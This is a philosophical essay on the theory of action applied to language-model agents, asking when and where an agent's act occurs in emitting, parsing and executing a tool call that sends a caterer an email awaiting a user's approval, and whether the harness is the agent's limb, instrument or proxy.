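It does not follow that a single token is a basic action. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before they train it, and another model might split the same address into four tokens instead of seven. The model does produce the address token by token, but the boundaries between tokens need not matter to anything the agent is trying to do, just as the places on the stone's path did not matter to the man. Dividing an act into smaller steps can therefore end at something too small to count as an action.

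Setiya's point about indifference applies differently to the address and the message in a call. Many wordings would accept the caterer's quote equally well, so an agent could be indifferent between "Dear" and "Hello". It can't be indifferent to the characters of the address, because one wrong character sends the acceptance to a stranger or to nobody. So the case for treating part of the call as a means to the whole is stronger for the address than for the greeting. That case also requires that something in the model is directed at the finished address while the model writes the first characters, which is a question for experiments.

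Small thinks that Thompson's argument matters even if the replies succeed. He objects to a common picture in which the agent forms an intention and skill then takes over, so that the fingers tie the shoelace by themselves. On that picture, the intention only triggers the movements, and the agent is like a spectator of her own fingers. Small separates two ideas that the word "basic" is used for. An action is basic if it exercises knowledge that the agent can use directly, and simple if it has no means and ends inside it. He argues that basic actions need not be simple.

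A tool call fits this description well. A trained model may produce it directly, even though the function name, address, subject and message each contribute to the whole. The call is therefore a better candidate for the basic action than any of its tokens. Small's complaint about triggers also counts against calling execution the bare model's basic action, because the model only starts send_email and does not guide the function as it opens a connection and hands over the message.

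### How tokens become a call, and a call becomes an email

Goldman gave the fullest account of the relation behind the word "by". He called it generation, and Pfeifer's *Actions and Other Events* (1989) sets out its kinds. In causal generation, an act has an effect, and the agent also counts as having caused that effect. Flipping a switch, for example, generates turning on the light. In conventional generation, a rule makes one act count as another in the right circumstances, as when a driver signals a turn by extending an arm out the window. In simple generation, the circumstances alone are enough. If George has just jumped six feet, someone who jumps six feet three has outjumped him. Augmentation adds detail to an act the agent is already performing, so running a mile generates running it at eight miles an hour.

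Löbner (2018), in *Cascades and grammar*, lists a compound kind of generation, in which holding a pen, moving it and pressing it on paper together generate drawing. A tool call's tokens are better described as parts of the call, because a model produces them one after another, whereas a person holds, moves and presses the pen all at once.

Once the string is complete, the kinds of generation fit Maria's case well. The harness contains a rule that output in a certain format counts as a call to send_email, so producing the string conventionally generates calling the function. Running the function makes a message arrive at the caterer's, so calling it causally generates emailing the caterer. The words of the message count as acceptance under the conventions of business, so emailing conventionally generates accepting the quote. If another customer was about to book the same evening, the agent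 has also booked it before that customer, by simple generation.

The best argument for the parsing view is that there is no call without a rule that makes the string count as one. If a harness has no function named send_email, or looks for calls in a different format, the identical string is only text that resembles a call. Likewise, an arm held out of a car window doesn't signal a turn unless a rule connects the two. What the agent did, under the description that matters, therefore depends on how the harness reads the tokens, and a theory based only on emission omits what made the output an act of that type.

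A rule can be in force before anyone applies it, so a driver has signalled even if nobody was looking. Likewise, the agent called send_email when it produced the last token, and would have done so even if the harness had crashed before reading the string. Goldman also requires that an act not come before or after the act it generates. The convention that such a string counts as a call therefore explains why the emission was a call, but it doesn't mean the call happened at parsing.

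A defender of the parsing view can reply that traffic rules exist independently of any observer, whereas the only rule in a harness may be what its parser accepts. The vllm-mlx parser, for example, treats the end of the text as a closing marker, so what a parser accepts can differ from the format the model learned. If the parser's behaviour is the rule, whether an output is a call depends on something that happens after the model emits it. The drawback is that a careless programmer could make it true that a model had called a function when, by the format it learned, it had not. I think the parsing view is right about what makes an output a call, but its account of when the agent makes the call is much less well supported.

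The causal step also needs a restriction. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* recounts Davidson's example of a man who shoots at his enemy, misses and stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The shot caused the death, but hardly anyone would say that the man killed his enemy intentionally. Suppose that send_email crashes, and that Maria, with the draft still on her screen, types the same words into her own mail program. The model's output caused an email to reach the caterer, but not by the route the call was meant to take, because Maria sent it herself.

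### One act or several

Anscombe and Davidson would treat these as descriptions of a single act, but Goldman counted a separate act for each property. Pfeifer defends the one-act view and discusses three objections to it, each of which has a counterpart in Maria's case.

There are three reasons to think that producing the call and emailing the caterer are different events. First, Davidson held that events are identical if and only if they have the same causes and effects. Producing the call caused send_email to run, but emailing the caterer did not, or at least it sounds wrong to say it did. Second, the agent emailed the caterer by producing the call but did not produce the call by emailing the caterer, and nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself. Third, the agent finished producing the call four minutes before any email left.

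Pietroski adds a grammatical argument. Booth shot Lincoln with a pistol but did not pull the trigger with a pistol, so the shooting and the pulling must be different events. Similarly, the agent emailed the caterer through a mail server and with Maria's approval, but it did not produce tokens through a mail server or with anyone's approval, so the emailing and the token production must also be different events.

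Pfeifer finds the case for several acts less clear than it looks. He notes that a driver can be said to signal in raising an arm and also to raise an arm in signalling, so the relation may not be one-way. He also argues that Goldman's account conflicts with the objection about causes. On that account, killing someone consists in causing the death. Since pulling the trigger caused the death, the killing looks like the same act, as Davidson said.

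Monroe Beardsley, in *Actions and Events* (1975), took a position between the two. He held that acts linked by causal generation are distinct, while acts linked by Goldman's other kinds of generation are not. For Maria's agent, producing the string and calling the function would be one act, and emailing the caterer another. The emission and parsing views would then differ only in how they describe the first act, and a real boundary would lie between the call and its execution. Most harnesses divide the work at the same point, though Beardsley's reason concerns causation in general, not who runs the code.

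### When the agent sent the email

Judith Jarvis Thomson raised the problem of when a killing occurs. In Pietroski's version, Booth shot Lincoln in a theatre one evening, and Lincoln died the next day in a boarding house across the street. It sounds wrong to say that Booth killed Lincoln that evening but Lincoln did not die until the next day, which suggests that a killing is not over until the victim is dead. But Booth had nothing left to do after he pulled the trigger. If Booth had died at that moment, Lincoln would still have died.

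Pietroski tries to satisfy both intuitions by distinguishing an action from a longer event that it begins. One event grounds another if the first is part of the second and causes all the rest of it. For example, the fall of the first domino grounds the toppling of the whole row. Booth's action grounds the pulling of the trigger, the shooting and the killing, which differ in how far they extend. On this account, the agent's action ended at 10:00:05, but the emailing of the caterer, of which the action was the first part, went on until 10:04:09.

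This works well if the harness sends every message immediately. In Maria's harness, the model's output would have to cause every later step in sending the email, including her pressing the button. It did so in a weak sense, since without a draft she would have had nothing to approve. But approving it was her decision, and she would have refused the same draft if she had disliked the price. Anyone who thinks that another person's free decision interrupts such a causal chain will say that the model's output grounded only a draft awaiting her approval.

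The one-act view puts the emailing at 10:00, which Anscombe would call odd but not false. Similarly, Lincoln's mother gave birth to a president in 1809, although he did not become president until 1861. As in Lincoln's case, the one-act view gives the time of the event we now call emailing the caterer, but Maria may want to know when the caterer was emailed, which was after 10:04.

Goldman's view allows two acts with two times, but he also holds that if it is correct to say that an agent did one thing and *later* did another, the first did not generate the second. If the agent is the bare model, "it produced the call and four minutes later sent the email" sounds wrong because the model did nothing at 10:04, so Goldman must date the sending to 10:00 as well. If the agent includes the harness, the same sentence sounds right, so the sending is a separate, later act and generation no longer explains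 how the two are connected.

Most philosophers assume that a means constitutes the action it serves, as raising an arm constitutes voting. Kelley argues in *How to perform a nonbasic action* that a means can instead cause the action, which allows for a wider view of what agents do, including mental actions such as deciding. A system of a model and its harness could then produce a call at 10:00 as a means that causes the system's act of sending the email at 10:04. This suits the execution view, but it helps only if the later event is something the agent does. It does not make the harness's work an action of the bare model.

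Suppose an operator permanently shuts down the model at 10:02 but leaves the harness running. Maria, who hasn't heard about it, approves the draft, and the caterer gets the email. This is like Booth dying just after he fired. The email is unaffected, because the model was not computing anything at 10:02 anyway. The only difference comes at 10:04:07, when the harness writes the result into the context and no model reads it. If the bare model emailed the caterer at all, it must have done its part by 10:00:05, as the emission view implies. On the execution view, either the model never emailed the caterer or a model that no longer exists did so at 10:04:06.

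If the operator shuts down the harness as well, the draft is never sent. A defender of the emission view can still say that the agent called send_email, but not that it emailed the caterer. Someone who counts the harness as part of the agent would say that the agent was stopped partway through, and needs a different account of what an act is to describe that situation.

### Acts that take time

Hornsby thinks that much of the trouble comes from treating actions only as finished events. Before Jones has buttered the toast, he is buttering it. The whole activity is present while he does so, and a photograph can show it. As with water in a bottle, one can ask how much activity there was, but one can't count it. There is an event to count only once the activity has stopped.

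This also explains unfinished acts. In one of Hornsby's examples, Ann sets out to run a mile and twists her ankle. She was running a mile, but there was never an action of her running a mile. Another runner, Clare, starts with no distance in mind and decides after a quarter of a mile to run a full mile, so her run becomes an intentional mile run only after it has begun. An agent's call might resemble either run. If Maria refuses, or the whole system stops at 10:02, the agent was emailing the caterer but never emailed him. And if the first token commits the model only to calling some function, the agent may begin to email the caterer several tokens later.

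The extended view comes from this way of thinking. If emission, parsing and execution are stages of one process, we don't have to choose one stage as the act, or explain how an email could have been sent before it left. On this account, what Maria approved at 10:04 was simply the continuation of a process that had already started.

The difficulty is the four minutes in which the draft waits for Maria's answer. Hornsby describes Jones's activity as something in which he "plays a continuing role", and it lasts only while he is busy with it. The model plays no role during those minutes. It isn't even waiting, because nothing in it is sensitive to whether Maria has answered. The harness is sensitive to this, since it holds the message and responds to the button. So on Hornsby's conception, a bare model's act lasts from the first token to the last. If the agent is the model with its harness, the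 act can plausibly last until the harness hands the message to the mail server at 10:04:06. Neither act includes the last three seconds, in which mail servers deliver the message, so a defender of the extended view needs some other ground for counting them as part of the agent's act.

An agent can, however, resume guiding the task as a whole. In Small's account of complex action, a person keeps track of how each step is going in light of the goal, and tries again or does something else if it goes badly. A model can do this whenever the harness returns a result. If the mail server had rejected the address, the model could have read the error, corrected the address and called send_email again. Over several such turns, accepting the quote looks more like one guided activity with pauses than a single output followed by its effects. But a model can guide the task only between calls. It cannot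 adjust a message that is already waiting for Maria, and it learns nothing about the sending until the sending is over.

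## Whether the act is the attempt or its success

Suppose that the agent runs twice from the same context and produces the same tokens, so that the harness receives two identical calls to send_email. Maria approves the draft in one run, but in the other she reconsiders the price and refuses. The two runs do not differ until she presses a button. The agent's act may be something that both runs contain, as the emission view implies, or it may be sending the email, which she allowed in one run and stopped in the other. Philosophers have debated the same question about human action, and they call the part that success and failure seem to share a *trying*.

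### The paralysed arm

Ludwig, in *Let me go and try*, describes someone who does not know that a drug has blocked the nerve signals to his muscles. When he decides to raise his arm, no muscle contracts and the arm does not move. He has not raised it, but it seems right to say that he tried.

Steward (2001), in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*, recounts a similar real case that William James reported in 1890. A patient of a doctor named Landry had lost all feeling in one arm but could still move it. With his eyes closed, he could put the arm on top of his head when asked. When somebody held the arm down, he opened his eyes and was surprised to find that it was not on his head.

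The argument from such cases is that the patient tried on the occasion when he failed. Nothing on his side distinguished that occasion from the ones when he succeeded, so he must have tried on those as well. The argument generalises to the claim that people try to do whatever they do intentionally, even if it takes no effort.

Wittgenstein would have objected, since he wrote that when he raises his arm he does not usually try to raise it. People mostly say "try" where there is some doubt or difficulty. Pietroski and others reply that saying only that someone tried, when she succeeded, is misleading because it suggests that she failed, but it is not false.

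In *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*, Ruben argues that if Landry's patient had merely intended to move his arm, that would not explain his surprise, because people often intend things and never get round to them. He adds that anyone who says the patient only believed he had tried must explain how an otherwise rational person could be wrong about that. This second reply doesn't carry over to a language model. If a model later writes that it tried to send an email, that statement is further output, and we don't need a special explanation for a model's output being false.

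### An act that comes before the movement

Steward sets out three claims from Jennifer Hornsby's book *Actions* (1980): many actions are bodily movements, all actions are tryings, and all actions occur inside the body. "Bodily movement" is ambiguous, because "the movement of Alf's arm" can mean Alf's moving it or the arm's going up. Hornsby means Alf's moving it, which is the one that answers the question of what Alf did.

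She has three arguments that actions are inside the body. The first is about verbs such as "raise". If Peter raised his arm, he caused it to rise, so his raising it seems to be an event that caused the rising, and the causes of such risings are inside people. The second is that someone who clenches her fist also contracts her forearm muscles, which contract before the fist closes. If her action causes the contraction, it must happen earlier still, and therefore inside her. The third is that some tryings never reach the surface of the body, so if actions are tryings, we have reason to think that all actions begin and end inside it.

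In a passage quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Ruben's work, Brian O'Shaughnessy argued that a trying is an event in its own right. When Landry's patient says "I tried", something at that time must make it true. The trying had a cause, his decision, and effects, the signals in his nerves. Whatever has a time, causes and effects is an event. O'Shaughnessy counted the trying as an action even when the arm stayed still. He disagreed with Hornsby about successful cases, holding that raising one's arm includes the trying as one component.

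Pietroski's main example is Nora, who tries to clench her fist while something holds her hand open. Her muscles contract, and she seems to contribute exactly what she does when the fist closes, much like someone who tries to fire a jammed pistol. If her action were the closing of the fist when she succeeds, it would have to be a different kind of event when she fails. Pietroski concludes that her action is the trying in both cases, and that when she succeeds, the trying causes the fist to close. He limits this to clearly intentional actions and does not claim that someone who absent-mindedly drums her fingers is trying to drum them.

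Pietroski and Hornsby disagree about whether a failed attempt is an action. Pietroski assumes that it is, though he allows that one could reserve the word "action" for tryings that have some effect. Hornsby wrote that "not all tryings are actions", as Ruben notes. On her account, when someone tries to move an arm and it stays still, the trying is the same kind of event as an action but is not itself an action.

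### What the refused call shares with the approved one

If we treat the production of a call as a trying, we have a clear reason to hold the emission view. Maria's refusal stopped the effect, as the hand holding down the patient's arm did, but the agent's own contribution was the same in both runs. Emission also fits O'Shaughnessy's marks of an event, because it has a time that the harness can record, causes in the context and effects in the harness. With people, we have to suppose that the contribution is the same in failure as in success, but for the agent anyone can check by comparing the outputs of the two runs token by token.

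This helps the emission view most if "the agent" means the model with its harness. On that reading, emission looked like making up one's mind because it happens inside the agent, but if Pietroski is right, an event inside the agent can already be an act. The refused call also comes closest to paralysis on this reading, since the combined system set out to send a message and no message left. The resemblance is incomplete because the system did show Maria a draft.

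For the bare model, the refused call is more like a letter that a secretary tears up than like paralysis. Producing the call is the model's counterpart of moving a hand, and in the refused run the model produced it without trouble. We can see that the letter's writer did something without needing a theory of trying.

The theory may even be a problem for the emission view, because Hornsby and Pietroski place a person's act before the movement, and tokens are the only movements that a bare model makes. The model's equivalent of paralysis would occur before it emits a call. Suppose the model gives nearly all the probability to the token that opens a call, but a developer's software for restricting the next token rules that token out. The model would write to Maria instead. If it tried to call send_email, it did so without producing any token of the call, so the trying cannot have been the emission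 of a call.

In *Action and Trying*, McGinn revises Davidson's remark about moving our bodies to "We never do more than try to do things". He thinks the boundary between the body and the rest of nature is artificial, because an arm may be partly prosthetic and a paralysed arm resists the will just as a heavy weight does. For him, the boundary that matters is between the will and everything else. This puts the harness and the mail server outside the act, as the emission view requires. But the sampler is also outside anything that could count as the model's will.

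Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue in *Trying without fail* that whoever tries to try to do something thereby tries to do it, so an attempt to try can't fail. But an attempt to produce a complete call can fail, for example when a limit on output length cuts the string off halfway through the address, so trying can't be the same thing as producing a complete call. A defender of the emission view could say that the trying is whatever production is under way, complete or not, but would then need to explain what makes half a call an attempt to email someone.

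### The cause of a movement and the causing of it

Steward accepts that actions are tryings and that many of them are movings of the body, but she denies that they occur inside the body. She sees no reason to think that someone who watches Jones raise his arm sees only an effect of what Jones did.

Steward's reply to Hornsby depends on distinguishing the *causes* of an event from something's *causing* it. When a washing machine spins clothes, the switches clicking and circuits closing inside it are among the causes of the clothes' spinning. But none of these events is the machine's spinning of the clothes, which the whole machine does in view of anyone in the room. Similarly, events inside Peter cause his arm to rise, but Peter's causing it to rise is something he does, and it happens where he is. When Landry's patient failed, his trying also happened where he was, and she thinks it makes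 no sense to locate it more exactly. She compares this to a game of musical statues, in which we can see that someone is trying to keep still although nothing moves.

Steward rejects the simpler reply that raising an arm is a process that includes the arm's rising. If that were right, Peter's getting the teacher's attention would include the teacher's noticing, so it would be a different action from his raising his arm. Each further effect would add another action. She wants to keep Anscombe and Davidson's view that there is only one action.

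If the agent is the model with its harness, her distinction counts heavily against the emission view. The model's output is then like the click of a switch inside the machine. It helps cause the message to go out, but the whole system does the sending, wherever its parts are running. She also holds that a bodily action normally lasts until the body has moved, and sometimes longer, as when a golfer follows through after hitting the ball. By analogy, the system's act would last until send_email has run at 10:04:06. The analogy is strained, though, because a golfer's swing is one controlled movement with no four-minute gap in the middle.

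If the agent is the bare model, Steward's view supports much of the emission view. The model causes the tokens to appear, and in the approved run the same act is also its causing an email to go out. She does not accept that a killing lasts until the victim dies, so by the same reasoning the model's emailing was over at 10:00:05.

Steward also uses an argument from Hornsby's later work that raises a problem for any attempt to find the act in a record of events. When Peter switches on a kettle, neurons fire, muscles contract, a finger moves, the switch goes down and the element warms up. Hornsby thinks that no further experiment could tell us how much of this series is his action, because we pick out actions by thinking of people who do things for reasons, and that way of thinking does not mark off a stretch of the series. The steps from 10:00:00 to 10:04:09 form a series of the same sort.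 If Hornsby is right, we could not find out which row is the act from a more detailed log of Maria's email.

According to Zárdai's *Agents in Movement*, Rowland Stout objects to dividing the series into a cause and a later effect. When the sea washes away a sandcastle, the collapse is part of the washing away, not a separate event that follows it. Stout thinks that a finger's moving is part of someone's moving it in the same way. Zárdai holds that an agent's movement is simply the exercise of an ability to move. Both suggestions fit the extended view or the execution view better than the emission view. They also depend on who has the ability. A model has the ability to send email only when it has a working harness, and Maria can block that ability.

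### Accounts without a common attempt

The argument from failure assumes that successful and failed actions have an element in common, which a disjunctive account denies. The account is modelled on a theory of perception in which seeing a lemon and hallucinating one are different kinds of experience, even if the person cannot tell them apart. When a person succeeds in raising an arm, the account identifies the action with the arm's rising. When he fails, there is a mere attempt, which is a different sort of event and not something that a successful action also contains.

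Pietroski admits that he cannot prove such an account wrong, but he gives a reason to doubt it. If Nora intends to lift a rock at noon, she will normally try to lift it at noon, and whether she is strong enough is not evidence of what she intends. So her intention should explain the same thing whether or not the rock moves. Ruben similarly objects that the account divides tryings into two classes for no independent reason.

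The two runs strengthen Pietroski's point, because the same context explains the same sixty tokens in both. They do not refute the disjunctive account, whose defenders already accept that two events can be alike up to some point and still differ in kind, as a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery do. Which account is more useful seems to depend on what we want to explain. What the runs share is enough to explain why the agent produced the call, but we need the difference between them to explain why the caterer is buying ingredients.

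Ruben goes further and denies that there are any such things as tryings, although he agrees that people try. In *A conditional theory of trying* (2016), he analyses the statement that someone tried to do something as a conditional, roughly that they would have done it if the conditions for success had been met. He therefore doesn't have to say where a trying is or what caused it. In the refused run, the agent would have emailed the caterer if Maria had approved and the mail server had worked.

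The review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this gets the order of explanation backwards. If Landry's patient would have raised his arm had nobody held it down, then presumably he had already done his part, and that seems to be an event we might as well call a trying. In the refused run, we can say exactly what the agent's part was, because the call is in the log. Ruben can accept that the model produced the call, as long as he denies that producing it was the trying.

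He argues that trying and acting are distinct. A man tries to stop a flood by starting a pump, lowering a barrier and closing a sluice, and the flood stops only if he does all three. He tries once and performs three actions, so the trying cannot be identical with any of them. If Maria had asked the agent to arrange the whole supper, it might have made one attempt with three tool calls in the same turn, requesting tables, ordering wine and emailing the caterer. Emitting a single call can still be an attempt to send a single message, but we cannot count an agent's attempts by counting its calls.

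Ludwig also thinks that there are no tryings, because he takes "she tried to open the door" to be short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door". On his view, "tried" relates what she did to a goal and does not name a further event. He supports this by observing that we can speak of someone's violent opening of a door but not of her "violent trying" to open it. Ruben (2022), in *Reply to 'attempts'*, similarly denies that "he tried to open the door suddenly" reports a sudden trying. This grammatical evidence is not decisive, since English also has the noun "attempt", and people can count attempts.

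Ruben's view of successful action is just as unorthodox. *The Metaphysics of Action* (2018) identifies a person's opening a door with the door's opening, which may happen far from the person's body and after the body has stopped moving. By the same reasoning, the agent's emailing the caterer would be the email's reaching him at 10:04:09, later than the execution view places the act. The review's objection is that when Jane melts some chocolate, the chocolate's melting is something the chocolate does, not Jane. Similarly, arriving is something the email does, not the agent.

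Timothy Cleveland accepts that there are attempts, but his *Acting, Willing and Trying* (1986) treats them as ordinary movements that the agent performs rather than as something inner. The paralysed arm is a hard case for him because there is no movement to see. He says that the man still performs some movement, intending it to raise his arm, without knowing what kind of movement it is. Ruben reports that Cleveland and George Wilson have brain activity in mind, and he objects that not everything inside a person that is necessary for acting is something the person does. We might say that someone fires his neurons by moving his arm, but we can't say this of the paralysed man, because he doesn't move his arm.

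Cleveland's view supports the emission view for a bare model without this difficulty, because anyone can read the tokens. The difficulty would return if software stopped the model from opening a call at all.

### The two runs compared

These philosophers were writing about people, and the table applies each of their positions to a model with its harness. The refused call is most like the paralysed arm.

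| Position | Approved call | Refused call | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hornsby | The agent acted; its trying was its sending the email | It tried, but performed no act of sending | Inside the system |
| O'Shaughnessy | The agent acted; the act began with a trying and included the sending | It acted, since the trying was itself an action | Inside the system, and reaching outwards if it succeeds |
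| Pietroski | The agent acted; its trying caused the sending | It acted, and the trying was the same | Inside the system |
| Steward | The agent acted; it caused the email to go out | It tried, but did not send anything | Wherever the system is, and no more exactly |
| Disjunctive account | The agent acted; the act was the sending itself | It merely tried, which is a different kind of event | At the sending, if it succeeds |
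| Ruben | The agent acted; its emailing the caterer was the email's reaching him | It tried, but there was no event of trying | At the caterer's mailbox, if it succeeds |
| Cleveland | The agent acted; it performed the operations that sent the email | It performed those operations that did occur, intending them to send the email | Wherever those operations occurred |

If the agent is the bare model, the middle columns differ much less. The model produced a call in both runs, so all these philosophers could accept that it did something each time. They would still disagree about whether emailing the caterer was a further act and when it took place.

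Only Pietroski's view fully supports the emission view's claim that the two runs contain the same complete act. Hornsby agrees that the events are alike but does not call both of them actions. The argument from failure therefore shows at most that the two runs have something in common. Philosophers who accept the same cases disagree about whether that common part is the act.

### Whether a language model tries

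All these accounts start from people, who plainly have intentions. Ludwig builds an intention into the meaning of "try", and Ruben's conditional account requires that the action the person would have performed be intentional. A sceptic who thinks models have no intentions will therefore deny that they try, and the case of the paralysed arm gives him no reason to change his mind. The cases can still show what to look for in a model.

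Trying does not require a feeling of effort. Ruben separates trying from the sense of strain that often goes with it, and cites a patient who could not move his fingers, knew what he was trying to do and felt no effort. So if a model feels no strain, that is not evidence that it isn't trying.

Every account requires an aim. It would be evidence of an aim if the call fit what Maria asked for and changed when her request changed, across many wordings and settings. If a developer has forced the model to call send_email, the function's name in the output is no evidence of an aim, though the choice of address might be. Ludwig also distinguishes attempts from preparation. Someone who buys paint to paint his house is not yet trying to paint it. Similarly, a call that looks up the caterer's address prepares for the email, and only the call to send_email could be an attempt to send it.

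Sensitivity to failure can't mean noticing the failure as it happens, because Landry's patient tried without noticing that he had failed, and was surprised when he opened his eyes. For a model, the nearest equivalent is what it does when the harness returns a refusal or an error. If the harness wrongly returned "message accepted" after Maria had refused, the model would probably tell her that the quote was accepted. Like the patient who thought his hand was on his head, it would be mistaken about the result, but the mistake would not show that it had never tried.

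Persistence is evidence of trying, but trying does not require it, since a person can try once and give up. Persistence can also be wrongly credited to the model. A harness might resend a failed message three times because a programmer wrote a loop, and the model would have no part in that. Ordinary mail servers also resend failed messages, and few people would say that they try in the relevant sense. Correction is better evidence, because a call that fixes a rejected address depends on why the earlier call failed. Whether models correct their calls reliably is an empirical question. On a thin notion of aim, which requires only behaviour that adapts as if it had a goal, a model that does so tries to send emails.

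It would still be unclear what the model was trying to do in the refused run. If the model had been told that Maria reads every message before it goes out, its call might be an attempt to email the caterer, which could succeed only if she approved. Or it might be an attempt to give her a suitable draft to review. On the second description, the model succeeded in both runs, even though Maria refused one of the drafts.

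## Whether the executing code is the agent's limb, its instrument or someone it asks

Whether the model in the refused run was trying to email the caterer or only to give Maria a draft depends partly on the harness's role. The model can email the caterer itself if the harness works like its hand, but it can only ask for the email to be sent if the harness is more like a clerk.

### What a language-model agent acts with

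AI textbooks usually define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, now often called actuators. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) list hands, legs and mouths as people's effectors and motors as those of robots. They name no effectors for a software agent, writing only that its percepts and actions are "encoded bit strings". In a later edition of the chapter, software agents act by writing files and sending network packets. The difference matters for Maria's email because the string of tokens is complete at 10:00:05, but nothing leaves for the mail server until 10:04:06.

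The 1995 chapter also gives a formula, agent = architecture + program. The program chooses actions, and the architecture runs the program and passes its choices to the effectors. In Maria's case, the model is closest to the program, the harness to the architecture and send_email to an effector. Similarly, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) writes H[M] for the agent formed by putting a model M in a harness H. But in *SkVM* (2026), the agent runs inside the harness, which dispatches its calls. All three papers describe much the same loop and differ mainly in what they call "the agent", but that choice determines whether send_email can be one of the agent's effectors.

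A robot's controller controls only the commands it sends to the motors, which may be slow or broken, but the motors are still part of the robot. So the model's lack of control over anything after the token stream doesn't prove that the token stream is its effector. *Agents and Environments*, another textbook chapter, divides an agent into a controller and a body, and lists sending a command to a website among the things agents do. If the model is a controller, the code that runs its calls may or may not be part of its body.

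### Acting while something else moves

Philosophers have asked a similar question about people. In *Agency and Embodiment*, Himmelreich examines the view that an agent must perform her actions herself, must move her body to do so, and has only a biological body to move. He tests it on two people who each want to break the window of an old shed. Twin Jim throws a stone, while Jim keeps still and fires a ball-shooting machine through a device that reads his brain signals.

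Twin Jim's breaking the window is an action, and Himmelreich argues that Jim's should count as one too, since only the tool differs. Every action has an agent, and every agent has mental states. The machine has none, so the agent must be Jim, who broke the window without moving his body. Himmelreich considers the objection that the broken window was only a consequence of what Jim did. He replies that the objection lacks an argument and seems to assume that each case contains at most one action. He accepts that his own argument does not count against theories that identify actions with tryings, such as Hornsby's.

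He then drops the three requirements one at a time and gets three kinds of action. These closely match the three answers about the harness, although his examples are groups, remote-controlled machines and artificial bodies. The table applies them to Maria's email, on the assumption that the model has the mental states he requires.

| Kind of action | Himmelreich's example | Who performs the emailing | What moves | Answer about the harness |
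|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended movement | Someone moves a prosthetic limb | The model | The model's own body, which includes the harness | Limb |
| Extended action | A pilot controls a distant drone | The model | The harness | Instrument |
| Proxy action | A spokesperson delivers a president's statement | The harness | The harness | Addressee |

The model is the agent of the emailing in every row, even where it does not perform the emailing itself. A sceptic who denies that models have mental states can use the same reasoning to conclude that neither the model nor the harness is an agent, so if the emailing was an action, it was Maria's. That is plausible when she has set the goal and pressed the button, but less so if the harness sends every message immediately and one goes to the wrong firm. The sceptic would then have to say either that Maria emailed a firm she had never heard of or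 that nobody emailed it.

### The limb answer

If the executing code is the agent's limb, the parser and the executor belong to the agent as nerves and muscles belong to a person. The main argument for this view is that the model has no other access to the world. *HarnessBridge* (2026) points out that the model receives only a representation of the environment that the harness has built, and that the environment changes only through actions the harness dispatches.

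The weakness of this argument is that something can be indispensable to an agent without being part of it. People need air to speak, but air is not part of them. Himmelreich's conditions for an artificial limb go beyond indispensability. He finds it plausible to count a prosthesis as part of someone's body if it is permanently attached and moving it is something she can just do. Four tests seem relevant to a harness: reliability, feedback, training, and whether the code exercises any judgement of its own.

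A harness that runs every call is about as reliable as a healthy arm. Maria's harness is less reliable, because she can refuse a call. But reliability can't decide whether a harness is the agent's limb, since a paralysed arm is still the patient's arm. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, Trott similarly notes that memory remains part of the mind even when it is unreliable.

The feedback test is harder to pass. People can correct an arm's movement because they get signals from the arm while it is moving, but the model gets "message accepted" only after the sending is over, too late to correct it.

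The training test gives different results for different agents. A model trained for a long time on one set of tools is like someone who has learned to use a prosthetic arm until it feels like her own. A model given an unfamiliar harness in its prompt is more like someone operating a borrowed machine from the instructions.

The last test is whether the code has any judgement of its own. A function such as send_email has none, and neither does an arm. But harnesses do more than run functions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* notes that when an agent contains several models, the harness must determine which of them acts at each step. *HarnessBridge* replaces part of the fixed code with a learned controller that processes what the model sees and the actions it sends out. The more a harness selects and revises, the less it resembles a limb.

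### A predictive core and an engineered runtime

Many circuits in real nervous systems act without waiting for the brain's higher centres, so these systems are less centrally controlled than the judgement test suggests. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) compares them with language-model agents. It is a theoretical paper that draws on other researchers' findings rather than new experiments.

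The paper divides an agent into a predictive core, which is the trained model, and an engineered runtime, which is the harness with its tools and its rules about permissions, retries and stopping. It calls the boundary between them the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's division of mind from body, but uses the name only to describe how control is split, not to make a claim about minds. In Maria's case, the model supplied the address and the wording. Engineers had already decided that messages wait for approval, how often the harness resends a failed message and when the task ends. The model can take these rules into account only if the harness writes them into the model's context.

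Everything that crosses the cut has to be text or a structured call that the runtime can parse. The paper calls this the symbol bottleneck. Suppose the model assigns 55 per cent probability to one ending for the caterer's address and 40 per cent to another. The sampler draws one, and the harness receives an address that looks the same as one with a probability near 100 per cent. The uncertainty has no effect on sending the email unless the model also writes about it or send_email has an argument for it. Engineers can add such an argument, but they need to know in advance which variables matter, and according to the paper, researchers only partly understand this.

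Brains, in contrast, developed as layers of feedback control. Even *E. coli*, a single cell with no nervous system, adjusts its swimming to what it senses. In vertebrates, fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem correct errors in posture, breathing and walking. Loops through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus help select among competing actions, and the cerebellum calibrates movements. Other systems broadcast signals, such as whether a reward was larger than expected, which adjust learning in many places. The cortex adds flexible predictions that influence these older circuits but do not replace them.

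Each layer can keep its own internal state and learn in its own way. A neuron in the spinal cord can control a muscle without information about where the animal is going. The layers are densely connected, so signals about the body's condition and errors in movement are continuously available and need no translation into a common code. The paper adds that prediction in brains exists to improve control. Developers, by contrast, first train a language model to predict text and only then connect it to tools.

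This comparison changes the test of judgement, because we don't treat a person's spinal cord as somebody else when it corrects her step after a stumble. So a harness that resends a message without consulting the model could still be part of the agent. The harness differs from nerves and muscles because so little passes between it and the model, and because people built its rules separately.

Separating the model from the code that executes its calls lets developers log, restrict and check what passes between them. Maria can approve messages only because code outside the model sends them. But the same model can be reliable in one runtime and unstable in another because of small differences in how the prompt or the tool descriptions are written. A person's skill also suffers when she changes tools, but she does not usually need new instructions to use her own arm.

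The paper places agents on a spectrum. At one end are "bounded services", which plan or check while people control any action. At the other are integrated agents, in which a trained system handles memory, stopping and recovery itself, including robots whose models turn images and instructions directly into movements. The limb answer fits integrated agents best. Agents like Maria's are in between, but the paper predicts they will move toward the integrated end. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train models on long sequences of tool calls. The model can then learn when to stop or how to recover from an error, even if the call format and the runtime stay the same. Training alone doesn't remove the cut, which concerns where the control functions sit when the agent is running.

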